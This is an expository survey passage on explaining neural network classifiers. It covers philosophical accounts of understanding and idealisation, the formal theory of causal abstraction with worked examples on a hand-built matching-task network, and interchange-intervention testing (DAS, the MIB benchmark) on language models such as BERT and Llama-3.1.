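Olah and colleagues then followed this description to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This inexact match still seems to give more understanding than the exact circuit for 0s and 1s. People could write the detector themselves because they knew what each stage was for. However, the mechanism explains only how InceptionV1 detects curves. A full mechanistic explanation of why it gives a particular photograph its label would have to continue through all the later layers.

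Kästner and Crook also show that knowing how a network works inside can help people predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made such mistakes easy to predict. A lookup table for CLIP would have included the labelled apple, but a person would have found the mistake only by thinking to look up that input.

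### Can a false model help more than an exact one?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a model can give people real understanding of a network even though it misrepresents the network. He is replying to critics of methods such as LIME, which explains one label by changing the input many times, recording the network's outputs, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. The critics object that the linear model computes something different from the network and sometimes gives a different output, so it offers only a rationalisation and an illusion of understanding. Fleisher accepts that the linear model differs from the network in these ways but denies that the conclusion follows.

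He argues by analogy with science, where models often contain idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. Students who learn it still understand something about gases, even though a more accurate equation exists. A biological model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they help biologists isolate the effect of repeated favours between bats.

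Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisation and argues that LIME has them all. A simpler model is easier to grasp. Setting a factor to zero flags it as unimportant, as LIME does when it greys out parts of an image. And leaving out some real causes lets people focus on the ones that interest them. A loan applicant, for example, probably wants to know about small changes to income, not enormous changes to everything else.

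Neither exact model leaves anything out, so neither has these benefits. But a model can give understanding without containing falsehoods. The two-out-of-three rule for the single unit, for example, is exact and easy to grasp. Idealisation becomes useful when every exact description is too complicated, which is probably the case for most networks that people want explained.

Exact models can also help people judge an idealisation. Suppose someone summarises the unit by saying that its output copies $A$. According to the table, this is right in six of the eight rows and wrong in the other two, where only $B$ is 1 or only $B$ is 0. People can then use the summary as they use the ideal gas law, knowing roughly where it fails. Without such a check, it is hard to tell an idealisation from a mistake. Fleisher offers signs of a good idealisation, such as successful predictions, but he admits that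 LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features matter and that small manipulations can mislead them. He shows that false models can explain networks, but we still need evidence that a particular model's errors are harmless.

### If a classifier is a mathematical object

All of these accounts, except perhaps Hempel's, refer to causes. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that explanations of classifiers are not strictly causal. He considers a classifier an abstract object because its makers define it mathematically and the same classifier can run on many computers. Electrical events in a chip cause other events, but the classifier is not identical to any chip. If the hardware malfunctions, the computer gives an output that is wrong for that classifier. The output could not be wrong if the classifier were simply whatever the computer does.

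Páez agrees that causal talk about networks is only an analogy, and he uses this to argue against accounts that require physical processes or mechanisms. Buijsman thinks much of the usual method survives. The output still depends on the input, in that a different input could have given a different output. For arithmetic, this leads to odd questions, such as what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, which some philosophers answer by appealing to impossible worlds. Such questions are easier to answer for classifiers, because we can run the program on the other input.

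Buijsman then restates Woodward's four conditions for an intervention without the word "cause". Setting a hidden unit of the digit network to zero meets all four. It changes the unit's activation, and the activation stops depending on the pixels. It affects the label only through the unit, and the decision to do it is independent of anything else that affects the label. Researchers can therefore keep using the equations of causal models.

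The harder problem is that mathematical dependence can run both ways, whereas people explain the label by the image and not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that a given output is compatible with many inputs, so changing the output does not determine a change to the input. Buijsman points out that some tools search for the closest input with a different label. Once someone has defined "closest", a claim about how the image would have differed if the label had been different can also be true. His own solution relies on the order of execution. In any run of the program, the computer needs the input before it can calculate the output, and changing the output afterwards does not change the input.

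Buijsman has to treat the classifier as an algorithm, in which some steps come before others, because a mathematical function has no order of execution and so can't give him the direction he needs. The network and the table are then different objects that give the same answers, and the mechanists can still ask which steps the network takes. If the classifier were only a function from images to labels, the network and its two exact models, the circuit and the table, would be three descriptions of the same object, with nothing inside it left to explain.

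In practice little else changes if Buijsman is right. The same interventions give the same results, and "cause" becomes shorthand for a kind of dependence. The difference would show in a hardware fault. If a faulty memory chip turns a 4 into a 9, the explanation is causal, but it concerns the machine and would not be part of any account of the classifier. Buijsman also allows explanations that involve no steps. For example, a theorem shows that no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. This explains why a lender's classifier fails at least one of them, whatever its weights.

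### Which disagreements are only about words?

The dispute over the indefeasibility thesis is largely verbal. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher could agree with Páez that a list of all the weights doesn't help people understand the network, and that a label nevertheless follows from the list. They differ over whether to call the list an explanation. Much of the dispute about causes is also verbal, as long as the computer works properly.

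Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think understanding requires truth, while Páez and Fleisher think a model can be false in some respects and still give understanding. The two exact models cannot settle this disagreement, because everything they imply about the labels is true. Evidence would have to come from testing whether people who use simplified models predict and correct the network better than people who don't.

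People also disagree about whether an explanation has to describe the network's interior. Buijsman's demand for generalisations can be met without looking inside, but Kästner and Crook's demand for functional organisation cannot. In Sun and Toneva's example, a model can check that a list contains each number once either by sorting or by counting. Someone who wrongly believes that a counting model sorts can still predict its answers. But to make the model tolerate one repeated number, they need to know that it counts, because they have to change the limit on the counts, which a sorting model doesn't have.

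## What is a causal abstraction?

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a simpler causal model that responds to interventions as the network does. The network is called the low-level model, and the simpler one is called the high-level model. Researchers can intervene on hidden units as well as inputs, so they can distinguish a network that sorts a list from one that counts its entries, even if the two always give the same answers.

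Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the left pair, same or different, matches the relation within the right pair. The answer is yes for two circles beside two squares, and also for a circle and a square beside a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not. If numbers stand for the objects, the correct answer is

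$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

In the simplest version, every $x_i$ is 0 or 1.

### An algorithm and a network

The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. As a causal model, it has seven variables. The inputs are $A_1$ to $A_4$. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The answer $C$ is 1 (yes) if $B_1 = B_2$ and 0 (no) otherwise.

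Geiger and colleagues also chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it solves the task. Its first hidden layer has four units, where $\sigma$ is again the ReLU function:

$$u_1 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2),\quad u_2 = \sigma(x_2 - x_1),\quad u_3 = \sigma(x_3 - x_4),\quad u_4 = \sigma(x_4 - x_3).$$

At least one of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is always zero, and their sum is the difference within the left pair, $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$. In the same way, $u_3 + u_4 = d_2 = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden layer and the output are

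$$v_1 = \sigma(d_1 - d_2),\quad v_2 = \sigma(d_2 - d_1),\quad v_3 = d_1,\quad v_4 = d_2,$$

$$y = \sigma(v_1 + v_2 - 0.99\,v_3 - 0.99\,v_4).$$

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. (The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without their minus signs, but the network needs them to solve the task.) With inputs of 0 and 1, there are only four cases:

| $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $y$ | Network's answer | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
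|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm give the same output for every input. To find out whether the algorithm also describes how the network works, we need a way to translate between their variables.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the definition on which most later work builds. It uses two maps. The map $\tau$ translates states, so it takes a value for every low-level variable and returns a value for every high-level variable. The map $\omega$ translates interventions. A high-level model $M^*$ is an exact transformation of a low-level model $M$ if

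$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ can translate. Here $M_I$ is the low-level model after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)$ is the state that results from running it. On the left of the equation, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state. On the right, they translate the intervention, carry it out on the high-level model and run that instead. Both routes have to end in the same state. This is the version for deterministic models in *Causal Abstraction*, while Rubenstein and colleagues compared probability distributions.

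The map $\omega$ must reach every permitted high-level intervention and preserve order. If one intervention sets everything another sets and more, the same must be true of their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues showed that if $\omega$ did not preserve order, leaving the low-level model alone could correspond to intervening on the high-level one.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition is still too permissive. Suppose no interventions are allowed on either of two unrelated models, and the outside conditions are fixed so that each has only one possible state. The equation then holds if $\tau$ maps everything to the other model's one possible state. A model of an election would therefore be an exact transformation of the digit network, and vice versa.

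Another of their examples shows the danger of choosing $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. In one model $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and in the other the two variables are independent. If the only permitted interventions on the second model set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other despite this difference.

Beckers and Halpern therefore let $\tau$ determine $\omega$ and required $\tau$ to reach every high-level state. They called the result a $\tau$-abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which they wrote with Frederick Eberhardt, adopted this definition for the same reason. A $\tau$-abstraction is a strong abstraction if the high-level model also permits every possible intervention on its variables. Constructive abstraction, their most restrictive definition, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables.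 Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful in practice, and it became the basis for work on neural networks.

### Alignment and constructive abstraction

An alignment specifies which parts of the network stand for which high-level variables. It sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, or cells, with a cell $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a leftover cell $\Pi_\bot$ for variables that the high-level model ignores. It also has a map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which turns the values in its cell into a value of $X$. For the matching task, Geiger and colleagues use this alignment:

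| High-level variable | Cell | Map |
|---|---|---|
| $A_i$ | $x_i$ | same value |
| $B_1$ | $u_1, u_2$ | 1 if $u_1 = u_2$, otherwise 0 |
| $B_2$ | $u_3, u_4$ | 1 if $u_3 = u_4$, otherwise 0 |
| $C$ | $y$ | 1 if $y = 0$, otherwise 0 |
| none | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4$ | none |

The alignment determines $\tau$ and $\omega$. We translate a state by applying each cell's map, and an intervention that sets whole cells by applying the maps of those cells. An intervention on $u_1$ alone, or on $v_2$, has no translation, so the high-level model does not describe its effects. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under an alignment if it is an exact transformation of the network under the resulting $\tau$ and $\omega$.

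We can check this for the input 0, 0, 0, 1. (Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables.) The left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the network's answer is no. We then set $u_1$ to 1 and $u_2$ to 0, the values they would have if the left pair were 1 and 0. This makes $d_1 = 1$ while $d_2$ stays at 1, so the output becomes 0, which means yes. Translating this state gives $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$.

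For the other route, we translate the intervention first. The map for $B_1$ turns the values 1 and 0 into $B_1 = 0$. If we set $B_1$ to 0 in the algorithm and keep the same input, $B_2$ stays at 0, so $C = 1$. Both routes end in the same state.

There are 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 such checks, because the network has 16 possible inputs and we can either leave each of the two pairs of units alone or set it to one of the three states that occur in ordinary use. The output depends only on $d_1$ and $d_2$, and both are still 0 or 1 after any of these interventions, so the four rows of the earlier table cover every case.

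The restriction to states that occur in ordinary use matters because the map can be wrong for other states. Suppose we set both $u_1$ and $u_2$ to 1, which no input can do. Because the two units are equal, the map classifies the left pair as equal. But $d_1$ is now 2, so the network treats the pair as unequal. Beckers and Halpern require each map to cover every possible value of its cell. *Causal Abstraction* allows gaps, so the map can be undefined for off-distribution states like this one. Such gaps are necessary for this network if its units can take any positive value. With $d_1 = 0.001$ and $d_2 = 1$, for example, the network answers no, although neither difference is zero.

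### Alignments that fail

Suppose we align $B_1$ with $u_1$ alone and put $u_2$ in the leftover cell. The unit $u_1$ is zero for both $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, but the left pair is equal only in the first input. No map from $u_1$ to $B_1$ can be right for both inputs, so this alignment fails even without interventions on hidden units.

An alignment can also fail when its maps are right for every input. The unit $v_3$ is 0 when the left pair is equal and 1 when it is not, and $v_4$ does the same for the right pair. Someone who only observed the network might therefore align $B_1$ with $v_3$ and $B_2$ with $v_4$. But if we set $v_3$ to 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the other units in that layer stay at 0, so the output is $\sigma(-0.99) = 0$, which still means yes. In the algorithm, setting $B_1$ to 0 while $B_2$ is 1 changes the answer to no.

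This alignment fails because $v_3$ contains the right information but has only part of the influence that $B_1$ should have. The network compares the two differences in $v_1$ and $v_2$, which get their values from the first layer and don't change when $v_3$ does. So even if a variable can be read from a unit, the unit may not have that variable's role in the calculation.

### Three operations that build an abstraction

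*Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment is a combination of three operations. In the matching task, these operations turn the network's 13 variables into the algorithm's seven.

Marginalising removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Removing the second hidden layer leaves nine variables, and the output's rule becomes

$$y = \sigma\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)\big), \qquad d_1 = u_1 + u_2,\quad d_2 = u_3 + u_4.$$

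Merging variables combines several into one. If we combine $u_1$ with $u_2$ and $u_3$ with $u_4$, seven variables remain. The value of each new variable is a pair of numbers, so the model loses no information about its state, but we can no longer set $u_1$ separately.

Merging values means treating different values of a variable as the same. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal", and (0, 0) becomes "equal". The output 0 becomes "yes" and 0.01 becomes "no", which results in the algorithm.

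This last operation is safe only if the merged values have the same effects on the rest of the high-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a medical case where this condition fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

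One merge that *Causal Abstraction* presents as valid seems to fail. In the example, a network finds the larger of two positive numbers by adding $\sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, $\sigma(x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$ and halving the total. The high-level model replaces the first two terms with a single bit that records which number is larger, and outputs that number. For the inputs 1 and 2, those two terms are 0 and 1, and the network outputs 2. If we set them to 5 and 0, their values for the inputs 6 and 1, the network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. The corresponding intervention on the high-level model sets the bit to "first number is larger", so the model outputs 1. The results differ because the network's output depends on the size of the difference, which the bit does not record. The abstraction holds if we intervene only on the inputs.

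### Variables spread over many neurons

In the hand-built network, each high-level variable has its own units, but this is rare in networks that learn from data. Their units tend to be polysemantic: one unit helps to represent several concepts, and one concept involves many units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find any sets of units that stood for $B_1$ and $B_2$ in a network trained on the matching task.

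To see how this can happen, imagine a network that solves the task but has only two hidden values,

$$p = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Neither can stand for $B_1$. The value of $p$ is 0.71 if only the left pair is unequal and also if only the right pair is, while $q$ is 0 both when the two pairs are equal and when both are unequal. Yet the network has lost nothing. If we plot its hidden states on a graph with axes $p$ and $q$, changes in $d_1$ move the state along one diagonal and changes in $d_2$ along the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers the two differences:

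$$d_1 = \frac{p + q}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{p - q}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If we now align $B_1$ with $d_1$ and $B_2$ with $d_2$, the algorithm is again a constructive abstraction. In a layer with hundreds of units, a high-level variable may likewise align with a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the units.

The rotation is an example of a bijective translation, a one-to-one map $\tau$ between the states of a model and the states of a model with different variables. To find the rules of the new model, we translate a state back into the old variables, apply the old rules $F$, and translate the result forward:

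$$F^*(v^*) = \tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big).$$

*Causal Abstraction* proves that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation. The translated model is no simpler than the original, but it may have variables that we can group into cells. Geiger and colleagues call the combination of a translation and a constructive abstraction "abstraction-under-translation". Rotating one hidden layer was enough to make the algorithm an abstraction of the network trained on the matching task.

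An intervention on a rotated variable is more complicated than an intervention on a unit. To set $d_1$ to a value $c$ without disturbing $d_2$, we have to change both hidden values:

$$p' = \frac{c}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{p - q}{2}, \qquad q' = \frac{c}{\sqrt 2} - \frac{p - q}{2}.$$

For the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the hidden values are $p = 0.71$ and $q = -0.71$. Setting $d_1$ to 1 changes them to 1.41 and 0, the values for two unequal pairs, so the answer becomes yes. An ordinary intervention sets variables to constants, but these new values depend on what the network would otherwise have computed. *Causal Abstraction* extended the theory to cover such operations, which it calls interventionals. It requires them to share two properties of ordinary interventions. If two interventions target different variables, their order makes no difference, and if they target the same variable, the later one overrides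 the earlier.

Rotations are not always enough, because some networks store information in a form that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols as an example. The drawback of allowing more complicated translations is that an algorithm can then count as an abstraction of a circuit that doesn't store all of the algorithm's variables. They describe a circuit for the matching task that stores $B_1$ and the final answer but never stores $B_2$. Since $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $B_1$ equals the answer, a one-to-one translation can recover it, which makes the algorithm an abstraction of the circuit. Under this translation, setting $B_1$ to 0 means replacing the circuit's rule for the answer as well as its rule for $B_1$.

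Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit uses the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms, though many people would say it doesn't really use it. They add that such an abstraction may explain little, since it poorly predicts what the circuit would do with new kinds of objects. It seems reasonable to separate whether the circuit uses the algorithm from how much the abstraction explains, but this means that a claim of abstraction is incomplete until it specifies which translations are allowed.

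### Input-output agreement as the weakest case

We can also put every hidden unit in the leftover cell. Marginalising them all leaves a model with two variables, the whole input and the output, and an arrow from the first to the second. This model is a constructive abstraction if it gives the network's output for every input. Input-output equivalence is therefore also a causal abstraction, in which the only interventions are changes to the input. The lookup table for handwritten digits is an example.

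The matching task shows how little this requires. With inputs of 0 or 1, the correct answer is yes exactly when an even number of them are 1. An algorithm that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$ therefore gives the same 16 answers as the original, so the two have the same two-variable abstraction. But the hand-built network does not compare $x_1$ with $x_3$. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 put all its hidden units in the same state, although $x_1 = x_3$ only in the first. No set of hidden units can therefore represent that comparison, even after a hidden layer is rotated.

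*Causal Abstraction* places LIME's local models in this weakest category. LIME measures how well a simple model $H$ matches a network $L$ near an input $x$ by their average distance over a set of nearby inputs $\Delta_x$:

$$\frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{x' \in \Delta_x} \mathrm{Distance}\big(L(x'), H(x')\big).$$

This makes LIME's simple model an approximate two-variable abstraction on a small region of the input space. The simple model may have its own structure, as a decision tree does, but LIME never compares that structure with the network's.

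For example, suppose we want to explain the hand-built network's answer to 0, 0, 0, 0, and the nearby inputs are this one and the four that differ from it in one place. The network answers yes to 0, 0, 0, 0 and no to the other four. A linear model that answers yes if $1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ is positive gives the same five answers, so the average distance is zero. But nothing in the linear model corresponds to comparing pairs, and it gives the wrong answer for 1, 1, 0, 0.

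### Matching the mechanisms as well

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. This would have made constructive abstraction the natural end of their sequence of definitions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture may be false.

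Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, to bring most of the earlier definitions into one framework. They also propose a stronger definition, component-level abstraction. Like constructive abstraction, it requires interventions to have matching results, but it also requires each part of the high-level model to correspond to a particular part of the low-level one. For causal models, the parts are the rules for the variables, and Lorenz and Tull call this a mechanism-level abstraction. In the matching task, the rule for $B_1$ corresponds to the connections from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the rule for $C$ corresponds to everything between the first hidden layer and the output.

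They proved that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction meets this stronger standard if and only if its partition into cells is "simple". A partition is simple if one high-level variable's cell can influence another's only through the cells of the second variable's parents. The hand-built network meets the standard because $x_1$ can affect the output only through $u_1$ and $u_2$.

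It would fail if we added two units that both copy $x_1$ and connected them to the output with weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, so every intervention that the alignment can translate has the same result as before, and the algorithm is still a constructive abstraction. But $x_1$ now has a route to the output that bypasses the cells for $B_1$ and $B_2$, and nothing in the rule for $C$ corresponds to it.

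Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice are simple. This seems unlikely for trained networks, at least if the cells are sets of units. Training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so $x_3$ would usually have some connection to the units that stand for $B_1$, and one such connection violates the condition.

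## How is a causal abstraction tested on a trained network?

Researchers test a proposed abstraction by copying some of a network's activations from its run on one input into its run on another, and checking whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. They do this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right. The hand-built network for the matching task needed only 256 checks, but most trained networks have far too many possible inputs to check them all.

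### The interchange intervention

This kind of copying is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. It needs two inputs, a base that the network processes and a source that supplies the copied activations. In the matching task, suppose the base is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0. The base's left pair is equal and its right pair is not, so its answer is no. The source's left pair is unequal.

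On the source, the algorithm computes $B_1 = 0$ and the network computes $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$. We copy these values into each model's run on the base and let the later steps continue as usual. These are the same interventions as in the earlier check of the hand-built network, so both answers change from no to yes. With a trained network, we know only the algorithm's answer beforehand, and we use it to predict the network's answer.

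This method copies the numbers that stand for "unequal" from the source, so nobody has to choose them. It also never sets $u_1$ and $u_2$ both to 1, a combination that no input can produce. But the copied activations and the base's other activations could still form an off-distribution state together.

A trial tests very little when the swap leaves the predicted answer unchanged. If the source's left pair is equal too, for example, the predicted answer is still no, and a network would pass even if the swapped units had no effect on its output. If pairs are equal half the time, the prediction stays the same in half of all swaps, so units with no influence would score 50%. Copying the entire layer would also score 50%, because the network would then give the source's answer, which matches the predicted one only if the two inputs' right pairs are both equal or both unequal.

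Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the prediction is right. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{s\to b} = H_{s\to b}\big],$$

where $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's answer to $b$ after the swap from $s$, $H_{s\to b}$ is the high-level model's answer after the matching swap, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

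### An early test on BERT

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used such swaps to study BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network.

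The procedure that generated the correct labels is itself a causal model. It works out how each pair of matching words is related, combines the results into relations between phrases, and ends with the relation between the sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT also computed these intermediate relations, taking one relation at a time and using a high-level model with a single intermediate variable. For each candidate location (a layer and a word position), they took 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly and swapped activations between every ordered pair, making a million swaps.

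They did not expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest subset of examples on which the abstraction held without exception, meaning that all swaps within the subset succeeded in both directions. For almost every relation, they found a sizeable subset for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. The relation between the two object phrases, for instance, aligned best with the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

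This was weaker evidence than it may seem. Only one swap in a subset had to change the predicted label, so a large subset could consist mostly of uninformative trials. BERT was also trained on labelled pairs of phrases as well as sentences, which makes it less surprising if it computes relations between phrases. Without the phrase pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%.

The swaps were more discriminating than probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Similarly, the unit $v_3$ in the hand-built network records whether the left pair is equal but lacks the influence that $B_1$ should have.

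### Distributed alignment search

The BERT study had to try locations one at a time and could only swap whole groups of units. Swapping whole units fails when they mix several variables, as in the network with two hidden values $p$ and $q$. These values are 0.71 and −0.71 on the base 0, 0, 0, 1, and 0.71 and 0.71 on the source 1, 0, 0, 0. Swapping $p$ changes nothing because it is the same on both inputs. Swapping $q$ turns the base's hidden state into the source's, for which the network's output is also no. Only a swap along the direction for $d_1$ gives the predicted yes.

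Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn such directions, called distributed alignment search (DAS). Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source, each a list of $n$ numbers. DAS multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the axes without stretching anything. It then replaces the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back. If $R_k$ stands for the first $k$ rows of $R$, the new activations are

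$$h' = h_b + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_s - h_b).$$

These $k$ rows span the subspace aligned with the high-level variable. The activations now match the source's within this subspace and still match the base's in all perpendicular directions. Researchers give each variable its own rows, and possibly its own source, to test several variables together.

DAS starts with a random $R$ and improves it by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. For each base and source, the high-level model supplies the label $y^*_{b,s}$ that the network should give after the swap. The loss is

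$$L(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_N\big(y^*_{b,s} \mid b,\ h_b \to h'\big),$$

where $P_N$ is the probability that the network assigns to that label after the swap. Training changes only $R$. The network's weights stay frozen, as does the high-level model, and the researcher chooses the layer and the size $k$ in advance. Because training optimises $R$ to make the swaps succeed, a fair test then measures IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

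Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to small networks that had learned the matching task perfectly, where each object was a list of random numbers. They compared three high-level models, all of which give the correct answer for every input. One computes both equality relations, one computes only the left relation and leaves the rest to the last step, and one stores only the identity of the first object. The table shows the best IIA for each model, in per cent, under DAS and two whole-unit methods. One whole-unit method searches through groups of adjacent units, and the other replaces the learned rotation with the closest alignment to single units.

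| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over units | Closest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equality relations | 100 | 60 | 73 |
| left relation only | 99 | 64 | 60 |
| identity of first object | 55 | 54 | 48 |

The 100% score came from the first hidden layer. In the third layer, no alignment for the two relations scored above 53%, probably because the network had already combined them.

The second experiment used a version of BERT trained to compare sentences differing in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both reverses the entailment. The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found both in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment to single units reached 51%. The paper prints identical scores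 for the search over units in both experiments, so one set is probably a mistake. DAS took about 18 minutes, whereas trying every possible set of 32 units would have taken an estimated $2 \times 10^{58}$ seconds.

The perfect score for word entailment did not show whether BERT had stored the relation between the two words or just the words themselves. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for word entailment and found a smaller subspace that represented the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that BERT had stored both words, not the relation between them. When they repeated this for the left relation in the matching task, the IIA was 51%, so those networks do seem to store the relation itself.

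All these scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, although the experiments also had separate test pairs. Using the training data hardly matters for the smallest matching networks, because a rotation of 16 units has 120 free parameters and DAS trained it on 640,000 examples. A rotation of BERT's 768 units has 294,528 free parameters and was trained on at most 24,000 examples, so its score on held-out data could be noticeably lower. DAS also raised IIA above chance in untrained networks with wide enough hidden layers, an early sign that the test can give false positives.

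### How current methods compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same networks, tasks and pairs of inputs. Researchers develop an alignment on public data and submit it for scoring on a private test set. The networks are four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. They are classifiers in a broad sense, since they choose the next word or word fragment from a fixed list.

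One task is to add two-digit numbers, and the proposed algorithm carries a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. For the base 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For the source 30 + 47, the carry is 0, so swapping it into the base should change the answer to 32. Other tasks involve multiple-choice questions, where the variables are the position and letter of the correct option. Others involve facts about cities, such as the continent a city is on.

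Unlike DAS, some methods learn only which features to swap, not the features themselves. The features can be single units, the directions in which activations vary most (principal components), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. The simplest method swaps all the activations at a given position. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, the largest of the four models. Each entry is the average IIA over the layers, in per cent, followed by the best layer in brackets.

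| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected units | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| All activations | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS does best on average, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the high-level model to build its features. Autoencoder features do no better than single units. The 100% for swapping all activations is weaker evidence than it seems, because near the end of the network the last position mainly holds the answer, and copying everything there also copies the letter. High scores are more informative about a network when the variable is far from the output, as the carry is.

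The carry scores are poor, and for Gemma-2, a smaller Google model, they are no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. A low IIA is consistent with either possibility, because it measures only the best alignment found so far, and a better one may exist.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition on the same benchmark. One team added non-linear steps to DAS training and raised the average score for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, but the variant it tried on the carry did no better than plain DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a more flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, so they want further controls before anyone treats the higher scores as progress in finding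 variables.

### What a score below 100% means

If every possible swap succeeded, the high-level model would match the network's outputs under all interventions of this kind. Trained networks rarely achieve this, so researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues call a high-level model with an IIA of $\alpha$ an "$\alpha$-on-average" approximate abstraction. An IIA of 81% means that, for a new base and source drawn in the same way, the high-level model has about an 81% chance of predicting the network's output after the swap.

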